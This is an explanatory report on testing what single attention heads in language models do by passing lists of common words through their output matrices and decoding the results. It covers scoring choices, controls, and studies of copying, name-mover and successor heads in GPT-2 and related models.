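# Probing attention heads with lists of common words: methods, errors and what the results show

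## What an attention head does and how its output is read as words

A word-list test is a way to find out what a single attention head does in a language model. An attention head is a component that selects earlier positions in a text and writes a transformed copy of their contents to the current position. The test measures only which next words the head makes more or less likely for a given input word. A researcher feeds common words through the head one at a time, converts each output into a ranking of the model's whole vocabulary, and looks for patterns. The head is copying its input if most words come out at the top of their own rankings, and suppressing it if most come out at the bottom.

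Much of the evidence comes from GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 and the running example here. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 in all, and represents each position in a text as a vector of 768 numbers. Current models are much larger, but researchers still use this one because others have already mapped many of its heads. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it partly because its results could be compared with that earlier work.

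### From tokens to scores

GPT-2 splits text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 entries, most of them English words or pieces of words. Tokenisers of this kind usually attach a space to the word that follows it, so the same word can be split differently depending on whether a space precedes it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token with a space in front but breaks into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. Anyone who compiles a word list for a head is therefore listing tokens and has to account for leading spaces.

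The embedding is a matrix with one row of 768 numbers per token. For each token in the text, the model looks up the row and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Newer models typically apply position inside the attention calculation instead, so the initial vector represents only the token itself (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

The resulting vector is the first state of the residual stream, the running total that the model keeps at each position. Every layer adds to it twice. First, the 12 heads each add a vector, which brings in information from other positions. Then the multilayer perceptron (MLP) applies a non-linear function to each position separately and adds its result. No layer overwrites the stream, but Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons clear space in it by writing the negative of what they read.

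After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final 768 numbers into 50,257 scores, called logits, one per token. A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Layer normalisation rescales the vector before each set of heads, before each MLP layer, and again before the unembedding. The equations below leave out this rescaling, as most introductions do, although it can change the result of a test.

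### What a head computes

In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the output of a head at position $i$ is

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j\, W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, which can be any position up to and including the current position $i$. The attention weight $a_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, sets how much position $j$ contributes, and the weights for a given $i$ sum to 1. The matrix $W_{OV}$, which transforms $x_j$, is the product of two smaller matrices. In GPT-2 small, the first compresses 768 numbers into 64 and the second expands those 64 back into 768, so a head can pass on only a small part of what the residual stream contains at position $j$.

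The attention weights come from a separate matrix, $W_{QK}$, which compares the vector at the current position (the query side) with the vector at each candidate source (the key side):

$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{64}}\right)$$

Elhage and colleagues named the two halves the QK circuit, which determines where the head reads, and the OV circuit, which determines what it writes once it reads there.

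In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". They found a few heads, which they called name movers, that attend from the last position back to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 over many such sentences. The QK circuit produces this weight, and the OV circuit turns the vector at "Mary" into one that raises the score of "Mary" as the next word. Across 500 samples, these heads wrote more strongly in a name's direction when they attended more to that name, with a correlation above 0.81.

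$W_{OV}$ does not depend on which position is attending, so if two positions attend equally to the same source, the head writes the same thing to both. Elhage and colleagues found that this causes errors in very small models. A head that links "keep" with both "in mind" and "at bay" must also make "in bay" and "at mind" more likely, because its OV circuit boosts "mind" and "bay" whenever it attends to "keep", whichever preposition comes last.

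The same independence makes a word-list test possible. Elhage and colleagues proposed a thought experiment in which one runs the model, records all the attention weights, and then runs it again with those weights frozen. In their simplified models, which have no MLP layers, the logits then become a linear function of the input tokens. For a single head, a researcher can also set the attention on one word to 1 and on everything else to 0. The sum then reduces to $x\,W_{OV}$, so the researcher can study what the head does to that word without finding a sentence in which the head attends to it.

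There is also a practical reason to concentrate on the OV half, which is harder to read. An attention pattern is a grid of weights that anyone can plot, whereas the vector a head writes is a list of numbers with no labels. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the QK circuit already legible and the OV circuit the opaque half. This slightly overstates how legible attention patterns are. Heads often attend to a default position, such as the first token, when nothing in the text matches. Elhage and colleagues note that the vectors carried from there are small, so a strong line in the plot may correspond to almost no output.

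### Reading a vector as words

To label the 768 numbers, researchers multiply them by the unembedding, as if they were the model's final state, and see which tokens score highest and lowest. This method is called vocabulary decoding. Its best-known form is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*. Nostalgebraist applied the unembedding to the residual stream partway through a larger GPT-2 with 48 layers, and the results often made sense. For text ending in "GPT-3, an aut", the decoded continuation was "oreceptor" at intermediate layers and the correct "oregressive" later.

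It is not obvious that this should work, since the model applies the unembedding only to its last state. The main reason it does is that every head and every MLP layer adds its output to the same stream that the unembedding is applied to at the end, so a vector added early is still part of the final total unless something cancels it. *interpreting GPT* also points to training, where weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over one big one and so keeps neighbouring layers in similar coordinates.

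Neither reason is a guarantee. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still perform the same computation, but the logit lens would then produce nonsense. How much real models change coordinates between layers has to be measured. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper that includes experiments on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, replaces the logit lens with a version that corrects for these changes. The corrected version's readouts are still noisy in roughly the first third of the model.

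The step from the stream to a single head follows from the same additivity. If one sets layer normalisation aside, the logits at the last position are a sum with one term for each component:

$$\text{logits} = x W_U + \sum_{\text{heads}} h\, W_U + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m\, W_U$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding, $x$ the starting vector at that position, $h$ the output of a head and $m$ the output of an MLP layer. Each term is a list of 50,257 numbers, one for each token, showing how much that component raises or lowers the token's score, or logit. Only differences within a list matter because, as Ferrando and colleagues note, adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. This is one reason researchers usually report a ranking.

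Each head's effects on the output can be arranged in a table. Multiplying a token's embedding by $W_{OV}$ and then by the unembedding matrix gives one row, which lists the head's effect on every possible next token. The full table has 50,257 rows, one for each token, and as many columns, or about 2.5 billion entries. GPT-2 small has 144 such tables. Because a table is too large to read in full, researchers sample it with a word list. A hundred common words select a hundred rows, and the researcher inspects the highest and lowest entries in each.

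The choice of unembedding affects what a row looks like. Elhage and colleagues warn against treating the unembedding as the inverse of the embedding. With nothing between them, the two matrices can at best predict the next token from the current one, for instance "Obama" after "Barack". GPT-2, however, uses the same matrix for both, in opposite directions, and *interpreting GPT* reports that decoding a raw embedding returns almost exactly the input token. A head that passed its input through unchanged would therefore look like a copying head in GPT-2, but might look like something else in a model with separate matrices.

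Variants of the procedure are still in use. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) multiplies the vectors that a model computes for parts of an image by a matrix built from attention heads, then applies the logit lens to get words for regions of the image. It also gets interpretable words when it applies heads to vectors from other layers, perhaps because the order of layers matters less than expected. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) drops the input word and finds the tokens whose unembedding vectors lie closest to the space in which a head reads or writes. This gives a set of words associated with the head but doesn't show which input leads to which output.

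### Direct and indirect effects

A decoded row describes the head's direct effect, the part of its output that the stream carries unchanged to the unembedding. Later layers also read the stream, so a head's output can change what they do. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three routes through later heads. The output can change a later head's queries or its keys, which affect where that head attends, or the vectors that the head moves. MLP layers provide another route. Vocabulary decoding leaves out all of these routes, which together make up the indirect effect.

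The omission can hide a head's whole function. In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers need to attend to "Mary" and ignore "John". Wang and colleagues traced this to four other heads, which they called S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John). These heads attend to the second "John" and write a vector that enters the name movers' queries and steers their attention away from that name. Because the vector acts through a query matrix, there is no particular reason for it to look like a list of names, or of any words, when multiplied by the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues found that in larger models the embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves ample room for such vectors.

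To separate the two kinds of effect, Wang and colleagues used path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but, along one chosen route, replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. When the route led straight to the logits, only a few heads near the end of the model made a large difference. Replacing the output of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) sharply reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". Replacing the output of 10.7 and 11.10 increased it, so those two heads had been lowering the model's preference for the right answer. The direct route in this method includes later MLP layers, so it is somewhat broader than the direct effect that decoding measures.

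Zhang and colleagues therefore classify vocabulary decoding as correlational evidence. A head may have a clear, sensible row but not matter to the model's answer, for example because another head does the same job.

### Early, middle and late heads

How much of a head's work shows up in its direct effect depends a good deal on its depth. This report calls heads early, middle or late if they are in the first, second or last third of a model's layers. In GPT-2 small, these are layers 0 to 3, 4 to 7 and 8 to 11, with 48 heads in each group. The boundaries are for convenience and don't mark any change in the architecture.

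A word-list test assumes that the vector a head reads at a word's position is close to the vector of the bare word, and that the head's output is already in the form the unembedding expects. The first assumption is more plausible for early heads, and the second for late heads. In GPT-2 small, a head in layer 0 reads only the embedding and the position vector, but 11 more layers of heads and 12 MLP layers come between its output and the logits. A head in layer 11 has only one MLP layer after it, but it reads a vector to which 132 heads and 11 MLP layers have already added.

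## How a word-list test is run

Word-list tests come in two forms. A weight-based test multiplies a few of the model's matrices together and needs no text. In a run-based test, the researcher puts each word into a prompt, runs the model part of the way, and takes the vector at the word's position. In both forms, the researcher then multiplies the vector by the head's OV matrix, decodes the result against the vocabulary, and scores where the expected token ranks. The choices made at each step can change the label a head receives.

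### From a word to a row of scores

The simplest weight-based test represents each word by its raw embedding. Elhage and colleagues wrote the calculation for all tokens at once as a single product, which in the row notation used above is

$$M = W_E\, W_{OV}\, W_U$$

Here $W_E$ is the embedding, and $M$ is the full table of a head's effects described earlier, with a row for each input token $s$ and a column for each output token $t$. Many papers write vectors as columns, so the product appears in reverse order and each input token has a column instead of a row.

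In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) derived nearly the same formula in a different way. They wanted to rewrite the head's matrix as a map from vocabulary scores to vocabulary scores, which requires a matrix that undoes the projection onto the vocabulary. They used the transposed embedding for this instead of the standard pseudo-inverse, because a person can read only the top few of 50,000 entries, and they found that under the pseudo-inverse those few represent the whole vector poorly. In GPT-2, the unembedding is the transposed embedding, so this choice gives exactly $M$.

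The formula omits the head's bias terms, which are constant vectors that the model adds inside the head. Because attention weights sum to 1, these terms contribute the same vector whatever word the head attends to. Omitting them can change which token ranks first within a row but cannot create a difference between rows.

Most of the studies below replace the raw embedding with an effective embedding, the token's vector after the model's first MLP layer:

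$$M_{\text{eff}} = \text{MLP}_0(W_E)\, W_{OV}\, W_U$$

The main argument for this comes from *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), a study of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so each token has one vector for both input and output, though the two uses may call for different vectors. Earlier work on the model had found that later layers often rely more on the first MLP layer's output than on the embedding itself. McDougall and colleagues tested this by subtracting the embedding from the residual stream right after the first MLP layer added its output. Over 3,000 documents, average cross-entropy loss, a measure of prediction error, went from 3.047 to 3.044, so the model did no worse without the raw embedding. The input to a head in a later layer is therefore probably closer to the MLP's output.

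In the real model, the first MLP layer also receives information that the layer 0 heads bring in from other words. McDougall and colleagues remove that attention, so their effective embedding depends on the token alone. In *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention*, Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2024) add the MLP's output to the raw embedding and report that this works better than the embedding alone. Wang and colleagues use the residual stream after the first MLP layer at each name in their sentences, so their test is run-based.

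No single input vector suits every model. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) applied the first MLP layer to the embeddings in five models but got better results without it in a sixth, Llama-3.1 70B. They also used raw embeddings for all layer 0 heads, which run before any MLP layer. A researcher who tries several input vectors and keeps the one that gives the clearest patterns risks overstating how clear the patterns are.

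Even where the effective embedding is the better choice, it only approximates the vector a late head receives. McDougall and colleagues measured how this approximation affects attention in head 10.7. They selected tokens to which the head paid an average attention of 0.21 and kept only the part of each token's vector that lay along its effective embedding. Attention fell by a median of 0.09. For a closer substitute, they ran the model with each token able to attend only to itself and to the marker that opens the text, and used the vector that arrived at layer 10. The median fall was then 0.06. These figures are for the QK circuit, but the OV circuit takes the same vector as input.

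### A worked example

Suppose a model has four tokens and represents each by two numbers, which serve as both embedding and unembedding. The first number separates cats from dogs, and the second separates singular from plural:

- cat (1, −1)
- cats (1, 1)
- dog (−1, −1)
- dogs (−1, 1)

The head's OV matrix keeps the first number and flips the sign of the second. Given "cat", it turns (1, −1) into (1, 1). To decode this, multiply it coordinate by coordinate with each token's vector and add. "Cats" scores 1 + 1 = 2, "cat" scores 1 − 1 = 0, "dogs" scores −1 + 1 = 0, and "dog" scores −1 − 1 = −2. Repeating this for the other three tokens gives the full matrix $M$:

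| Input | cat | cats | dog | dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| cats | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| dog | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| dogs | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

A researcher who tests a head on only "cat" and "dog" sees "cats" and "dogs" as the top outputs, scores the head at 100%, and concludes that it forms plurals. Adding the plurals to the list shows that the head also turns "cats" into "cat" and "dogs" into "dog". It switches number in both directions, so the plural label is wrong for half the words. The original score was calculated correctly, but a list of only singular nouns can't distinguish forming plurals from switching number.

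The lowest-scoring word for "cat" is "dog", and for "cats" it is "dogs", so one could also describe the head as suppressing the other animal in the same grammatical number. A researcher who reads only the top of the ranking would miss this.

One can also test a matrix this small without a word list. Ferrando and colleagues describe a copying statistic that counts the positive eigenvalues of $M$. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix multiplies a particular mixture of tokens, leaving it otherwise unchanged. Here the matrix multiplies the mixture "cat plus cats, minus dog and dogs" by 4, so the head copies the animal. It multiplies the mixture "plurals minus singulars" by −4, so the head swaps singular and plural. The statistic would class this head as half copying, which is fair, but the count alone doesn't show that the head copies the animal rather than the singular or plural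 form.

### Scoring the rankings

The most common score is the top-k hit rate. The researcher writes down a set $D$ of pairs, each with an input token $s$ and an expected output $t$, and counts how often the expected token is among the $k$ highest entries in the input's row $m_s$. In the notation of Elhelo and Geva,

$$\phi = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D} \mathbb{1}\left[t \in \text{top-}k(m_s)\right]$$

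where the bracketed term is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. For a copying test, $t$ is the same as $s$.

Whether a word counts as a hit can depend on $k$. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, decoded head 9.1 of GPT-2 small, which tends to raise the score of the next item in a sequence. For "78" the top three tokens were "79", "80" and "81", a hit at any $k$. For "six" they were "seventh", "eighth" and "seven", a miss at $k=1$ but a hit at $k=3$. For "August" they were "ighth", "eighth" and "ninth". August is the eighth month, so the first two tokens give its own position in the year and the third gives September's. If the expected answer is "September", this is a miss even at $k=3$.

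A larger $k$ also lets one row count towards several behaviours. Lan and colleagues used $k=5$ and found that, on the numerals from 1 to 97, head 9.1 scored 87.37% for producing the next number and 59% for copying. These scores add up to 146.37%, so for at least 46% of the numerals both the next number and the numeral itself were in the top five, and neither score alone is enough to identify what the head mainly does.

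Elhelo and Geva set $k=1$ for copying and $k=10$ for other relations in models with about 50,000 tokens. They raised these values to 3 and 25 for the Llama-3.1 models, which have about 130,000 tokens, because a larger vocabulary holds more versions of the same word. They list several spellings of "please" and the German "Bitte" among the Llama tokens for that word, and any of these can push the expected token down the ranking even if the head does the same thing.

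*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) compares the expected word only with the other words in its series. For "Monday", a head passes if "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day. A head counts as a successor head if it passes on more than half of the paper's words. This test is much easier to pass by chance than one that requires the expected word to rank in the top ten of the whole vocabulary. A random ranking puts the right day first among seven 14% of the time, but puts a given token in the top ten of 50,257 only 0.02% of the time. Comparing words within a series also shows only whether the head distinguishes Tuesday from the other days, so a head could pass even if an unrelated word outscored all of them.

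Hit rates discard a lot of information, since a token in 11th place and one in 40,000th place are both misses at $k=10$. Researchers studying copying or suppression can instead report the rank of the input word in its own row. McDougall and colleagues did this for the entire vocabulary of GPT-2 small. For head 10.7, 84.70% of tokens were among the ten lowest entries of their own rows, and 98.86% were in the lowest 5%. The second standard is looser, because the lowest 5% covers about 2,500 tokens.

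To measure suppression with a hit rate, researchers reverse the sign of either the OV matrix, as Wang and colleagues did, or the row of scores, as Elhelo and Geva did. Either way, the tokens the head lowers most move to the top of the ranking, and the same formula applies. A low copying score is not evidence of suppression. In the worked example, every input word scores 0 in its own row, which is the middle of the ranking, so the head neither copies nor suppresses it.

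All these scores depend on the order of the tokens and ignore how strongly the head responds. Elhelo and Geva measure strength separately, as the length of a word's vector after the OV matrix divided by its length before:

$$\sigma_s = \frac{\lVert e_s W_{OV} \rVert}{\lVert e_s \rVert}$$

where $e_s$ is the word's input vector. A ratio near zero means that the head writes almost nothing for that word, and the top of its ranking may then be of little consequence. They use the ratio to find the words on which a head acts most strongly. Picking the largest entries of $M$ would favour tokens that simply have long vectors, and could fill the selection with entries from a single row. In GPT-2 xl, the two ways of choosing produced almost entirely different sets, with an average overlap of 0.01 on a scale where 1 means identical. The ratio has an opposite blind spot, as it is the same for any two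 outputs of equal length. For all four words in the example it is exactly 1.

The studies introduced so far combine these options differently:

| Study | Vector given to the head | What counts as a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Residual stream after the first MLP layer, from a real sentence | Input name in the top 5 |
| Gould and colleagues | First MLP layer's output | Next item outscores the rest of its series |
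| McDougall and colleagues | First MLP layer's output, without attention | Input token among the 10 lowest |
| Elhelo and Geva | First MLP layer's output, with exceptions | Expected token in the top 1 to 25, depending on model and relation |
| Xiao and colleagues | Embedding plus first MLP layer's output | No fixed rule; they inspect the top 10 |

### Choosing the words

For their copying test, Elhelo and Geva drew 500 strings at random from the 10,000 most frequent in a list based on Google Books. Such a sample is very different from the top hundred words, which in English are mostly function words such as "of", "the" and "their".

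Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small suppresses most of the vocabulary, but the tokens McDougall and colleagues found it suppresses least include "of", "that", "their", "most", "as", "this", "for", "the", "in", "to" and "a". This may be partly because function words tend to have shorter unembedding vectors in that model. Someone who tested the head on the twenty most common English words might well conclude that it does not suppress its input. Scoring function words and content words separately is a sensible precaution.

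Capitalization and leading spaces both affect how a word is tokenized. For example, "The" and "the" are different tokens. Elhelo and Geva put a space before every word so that more of them would remain single tokens. Lan and colleagues did the same for number words, because without the space GPT-2 splits "eleven" into two tokens and "seventeen" into three. Gould and colleagues included words both with and without the space.

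Spelling variants also affect the output. McDougall and colleagues looked at cases in ordinary text where the word that head 10.7 attended to was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of them, the most suppressed token was a variant of the word, such as its plural, its capitalised form or the same word with a space. A test with $k=1$ would count all of these cases as failures, so a researcher has to decide in advance whether a variant counts as the same word.

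Weight-based tests leave out words that split into several tokens, because these words have no single row in $M$. Of Elhelo and Geva's 500 strings, 450 remained with Llama's tokeniser, 436 with GPT-2's and 432 with that of Pythia, a family of openly released research models. The lists therefore differ slightly between models. The loss can be more serious for a short series. Llama-2 splits "10", "11" and "12" into separate digits, so Lan and colleagues could use only the numbers 1 to 9 with that model.

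Running the model on prompts can show whether results carry over to the multi-token words that the list excludes. Elhelo and Geva put such words into short prompts for three models and read each head's output at the word's last token. In 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation, the score computed from the head's weights predicted its output about as well as it had for single-token words, or better. In the other 11, the correlation between score and output fell by at most 0.13.

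Sorting words by part of speech needs care because a token on its own doesn't have one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, and a weight-based test can't distinguish the two uses. Lists of word forms, such as "big" and "bigger" or "ask" and "asked", are more workable. They should include irregular forms too, because "ask" and "asked" fit both a head that produces past tenses and one that favours words ending in "-ed", while "eat" and "ate" fit only the first.

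Short lists produce false positives when a researcher searches many heads. Under Gould and colleagues' scoring rule, a head that ranked the days of the week at random would get more than half of them right about 1% of the time. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so one or two would be expected to pass by luck. Gould and colleagues reduce this risk by pooling eight series, but one series is the numbers from 1 to 200, and the other seven combined have fewer than 100 items before spelling variants. A head that only incremented numerals could therefore pass. They also report separate scores for each series in three models, which are better evidence that a head handles more than numerals.

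### Controls

Even a high hit rate should be compared with a baseline, such as the rate for randomly initialised heads. For every layer of six models, Elhelo and Geva generated as many random matrices as there were heads, drawing the entries from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the real OV matrices, and ran all their relation tests on these matrices. In GPT-2 xl, 5 of 1,200 random matrices passed the threshold for at least one relation, compared with 250 trained heads. No random matrix passed in the other five models.

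Elhelo and Geva's comparison with random matrices makes it unlikely that the scores come only from similarities between token vectors. However, they drew every entry of the random matrices independently, so these matrices lack the low rank of a real head's matrix. Drawing a head's two smaller matrices at random and multiplying them would give a closer match.

Comparing a head with other trained heads is a stricter test than comparing it with chance. A random ranking would put the right name among five tokens about 0.01% of the time, but when Wang and colleagues ran their suppression score on names, the average head in GPT-2 small scored 12%. A head that scored 10% would therefore be far above chance but ordinary for the model. Heads in the same layer make the best comparison because they all read the same residual stream and are equally far from the unembedding. If only one head in a layer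 shows a pattern, the cause must lie in that head's OV matrix.

Xiao and colleagues compared three heads in layer 16 of a 6.9-billion-parameter model whose heads can share attention weights. They ran object words through each head. Head 11 turned object words into their categories. The other two heads did not, and one of them, head 2, tended to copy the word.

Shuffling the pairs tests whether the output depends on the input. Suppose a head gets a high hit rate on a list that pairs France with Paris and Egypt with Cairo. The researcher then reassigns the capitals, so that France goes with Cairo, and scores the head again. If the rate hardly changes, the head raises capital cities in general whenever it reads a country. In the worked example, pairing "cat" with "dogs" and "dog" with "cats" cuts the hit rate from 100% to zero at $k=1$. Gould and colleagues' scoring rule includes a similar control,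 since a head that raised all seven days equally would get no credit for Tuesday.

As a control, a researcher should also decode the input vector directly, without the head. In the worked example this gives "cat" a score of 2 for itself and 0 for "cats", so the head caused the shift to the plural. In real vocabularies, related words have similar vectors to begin with. For the pairs of related tokens that McDougall and colleagues examined, the average cosine similarity was 0.520, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 that they are unrelated. Decoding "cat" without the head might therefore put "cats" in the top ten. A head that only copied its input would produce the same ranking and could pass a test for plurals. The control works only if it uses the same input vector as the test, including when that vector is the effective embedding.

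None of these comparisons helps if the score picks up a different mechanism from the intended one. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) gives an example from an attention-based search for successor heads in three models with about a billion active parameters each. The search looked for heads that attend strongly from the latest item in a sequence to itself. The top heads in OLMo 1B and its sister model OLMoE put at least 78% of their attention on that item. In Pythia 1B, the top-ranked head put 91% of its attention on the previous token and only 7% on the item itself. It ranked first because it put so little attention on anything else. All three models could continue the sequences, with accuracies between 76% and 81%, so the error was in how the search picked heads. Looking at the raw attention weights was enough to reveal it, and reading a few decoded rows in full serves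 the same purpose in a word-list test.

### Naming a pattern after seeing it

Many word-list tests start without a hypothesis. The researcher runs a hundred words through a head, reads the top ten outputs for each, and looks for a theme among the thousand tokens. Some theme nearly always turns up. If the researcher then calls the head a "month head" and reports how many of the same words fit, the result will look good whatever the head does, because those words suggested the name. Comparisons with random heads and shuffled pairs can't fully correct for this unless the researcher searches their outputs for themes just as freely.

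To avoid this, the researcher treats the first list as a source of guesses. Before running any new words, the researcher writes down the rule, the expected output for each word, the value of $k$ and how to treat spelling variants. The new list should include words on which rival rules disagree, such as the plurals in the worked example, and words on which the head should have no particular effect.

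Gould and colleagues used held-out words in this way to test their idea that the vectors successor heads take as input have separate parts for a word's position and its series. For "February", the position is second and the series is months. They trained a linear map to separate the two parts, using series such as numbers, days and months, and then tried it on Roman numerals, which were not in the training data. Combining the position from "II" with the series from "January" gave a vector that decoded to "February". They report that this worked for every numeral up to XII except I, V and X, which are also letters of the alphabet. For "I", the map returned nine, the letter's position in the alphabet. But the successor head did not always produce the next item when they passed the recombined vectors through it.

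## Tests of one behaviour: copying, suppressing and counting on

Researchers have tested particular heads for copying a word, suppressing it, or counting on to the next item in a series. Some also checked whether the result held on real text, or whether the model got worse without the head.

### Copying in a one-layer model

Elhage and colleagues tested for copying in a model with one layer of 12 attention heads and no MLP layers. Nothing comes between these heads and the unembedding, so, apart from layer normalisation, the table $M$ gives each head's whole effect on the next token. The raw embedding is also the right input vector, because no earlier layer has added anything to it.

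They used the eigenvalue statistic described earlier, which covers the whole vocabulary at once, instead of a word list. The mixture of tokens behind a positive eigenvalue might contain every capitalisation of one word, or it might set plural words against singular ones, so that each group raises the scores of its own members and lowers those of the other group.

A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many of its eigenvalues are complex numbers. Elhage and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in heads with randomly initialised weights. In the trained model, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to copy to a significant degree, and they got the same impression from reading the tables.

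Positive eigenvalues are still not proof of copying. As Elhage and colleagues point out, a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and yet lower the score of some of the tokens it reads. A made-up head with a vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show this:

| Input | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 3 |
| B | −2 | 4 |

The eigenvalues of this table are 1 and 2, so the head scores as fully copying on this statistic. But it lowers A when it reads A. It raises B whether it reads A or B, and B comes first in both rows.

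This happens because the two eigenvectors, which are mixtures of A and B, point in almost the same direction. The head leaves "A minus B" unchanged and doubles "2A minus 3B". Token A equals three times the first mixture minus the second. The head doubles only the part that is subtracted, so A gets a negative score.

If all the eigenvalues are positive, the head must copy on average. The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, which here holds each token's effect on its own score, so the average token must raise its own score. But a few strongly copied tokens can outweigh many that the head suppresses. For example, a matrix with eigenvalues 1 and 2 can have −1 and 4 on its diagonal.

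Elhage and colleagues also looked at the diagonal itself, and at how often a token is among the $k$ tokens it raises most. Both measures indicated copying in the same model, but the researchers considered neither a complete definition. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a copy. In slightly larger models they often saw heads that pick up gender, number or tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose the right pronoun or verb form. Such a head would fail a top-k test, since the word itself need not rank high, but would probably count as copying by its eigenvalues.

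### Name movers and their backups

Path patching had already shown that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 of GPT-2 small raise the score of the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues then ran their copying test to find out whether these three heads copy names in general or only help with the particular answers in those sentences.

The researchers used the names in 1,000 sample sentences as the word set. They built the sentences from 15 templates with randomly chosen names, places and objects. Their copy score measures how often the name is among the top five decoded tokens. To calculate it, they used the residual stream after the first MLP layer and applied the final layer normalisation before decoding. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for the average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, which make the right answer less likely, scored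 98% on the reversed version of the test.

Because the list contained only names, this result supports the label "name mover" but not the broader claim that the heads copy any word they read. It also doesn't show how much the model relies on them. To find out, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three heads at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. The average keeps the information that the head writes a name but removes which name it is.

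The intact model scored the right name 3.56 logits above the wrong one on average. Knocking out the name movers shrank this gap by only 5%. A second round of path patching found that other heads had taken over, and Wang and colleagues named the eight strongest backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these closely resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy them, one mostly copies the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. The model therefore contained several more heads that could copy names, but they contributed much less to the answer while the name movers were working.

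McDougall and colleagues later explained part of this compensation. For every head after the name movers, they measured how much the knockout changed its contribution to the gap between the two names, then divided that by the total change. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39%. These heads suppress names that the model is already predicting, so they suppress less when the name movers stop promoting "Mary". Backup heads attend less to a name when a name mover copies it, so they attend to it more, and copy it more, once the name mover is gone.

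In the first version of the paper, McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that raises the right name, and let only this change reach the later heads' queries. Most backup heads hardly responded, so the signal that holds them back lies mostly in other directions of the output, which a copy score doesn't measure.

Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Dropout can't fully explain this kind of compensation, since McDougall and colleagues also found heads that suppress copied words, though weaker ones, in Pythia models trained without dropout.

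The heads' roles also look different in other models. In GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads with a direct effect on the answer, but not all of them attend to the two names. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, McDougall and colleagues found much smaller direct effects and no clear split between helpful and harmful heads.

Researchers still use the task with GPT-2 small, and the model's success rate depends on how they measure it. Wang and colleagues found that the model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of 79.7%, which it describes as within the expected range. The gap may come from different sentences or from a stricter rule, such as requiring the right name to score above everything else in the vocabulary instead of just the wrong name.

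### Successor heads

A test for counting on requires the head to produce a word that isn't in its input. Gould and colleagues observed that Pythia-1.4B completes "If this is January, the next is" with "February", and looked for single heads that could do this step. Their word set has eight series: numerals, number words, ordinals such as "first", days, months, abbreviated days, abbreviated months, and letters. Days and months wrap around, so the expected output for "Sunday" is "Monday", but "Z" has no successor.

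Gould and colleagues used the scoring rule described earlier to find successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They studied one in detail, head 12.0 of Pythia-1.4B, which had the highest score in that model.

A high score could mean that the head has stored each pair separately, or that it uses something the series have in common. To find out which, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few recurring directions, on the vectors of ordered words. For each numeral, they identified the direction that mattered most for getting the next number. On average, 58.5% of the numerals ending in a given digit had the same most important direction. When they passed the direction for one digit through the head, the head's output favoured numerals ending in the next digit.

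Other series partly use the same code. A linear classifier trained only on numerals gave the right last digit for 94 of 102 items from the other seven series. For example, it gave 2 for both "February" and "second". When Gould and colleagues edited the vector for "fifth" by removing the direction for 5 and adding the one for 7, the head's highest-scoring ordinal became "eighth", as it would be for "seventh".

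When the new digit was at least as large as the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numerals from 20 to 29 and 53% for months. Edits to a smaller digit mostly failed, and the directions could not steer days or letters at all. The shared digits therefore explain some, but not all, of what the head does with ordered words.

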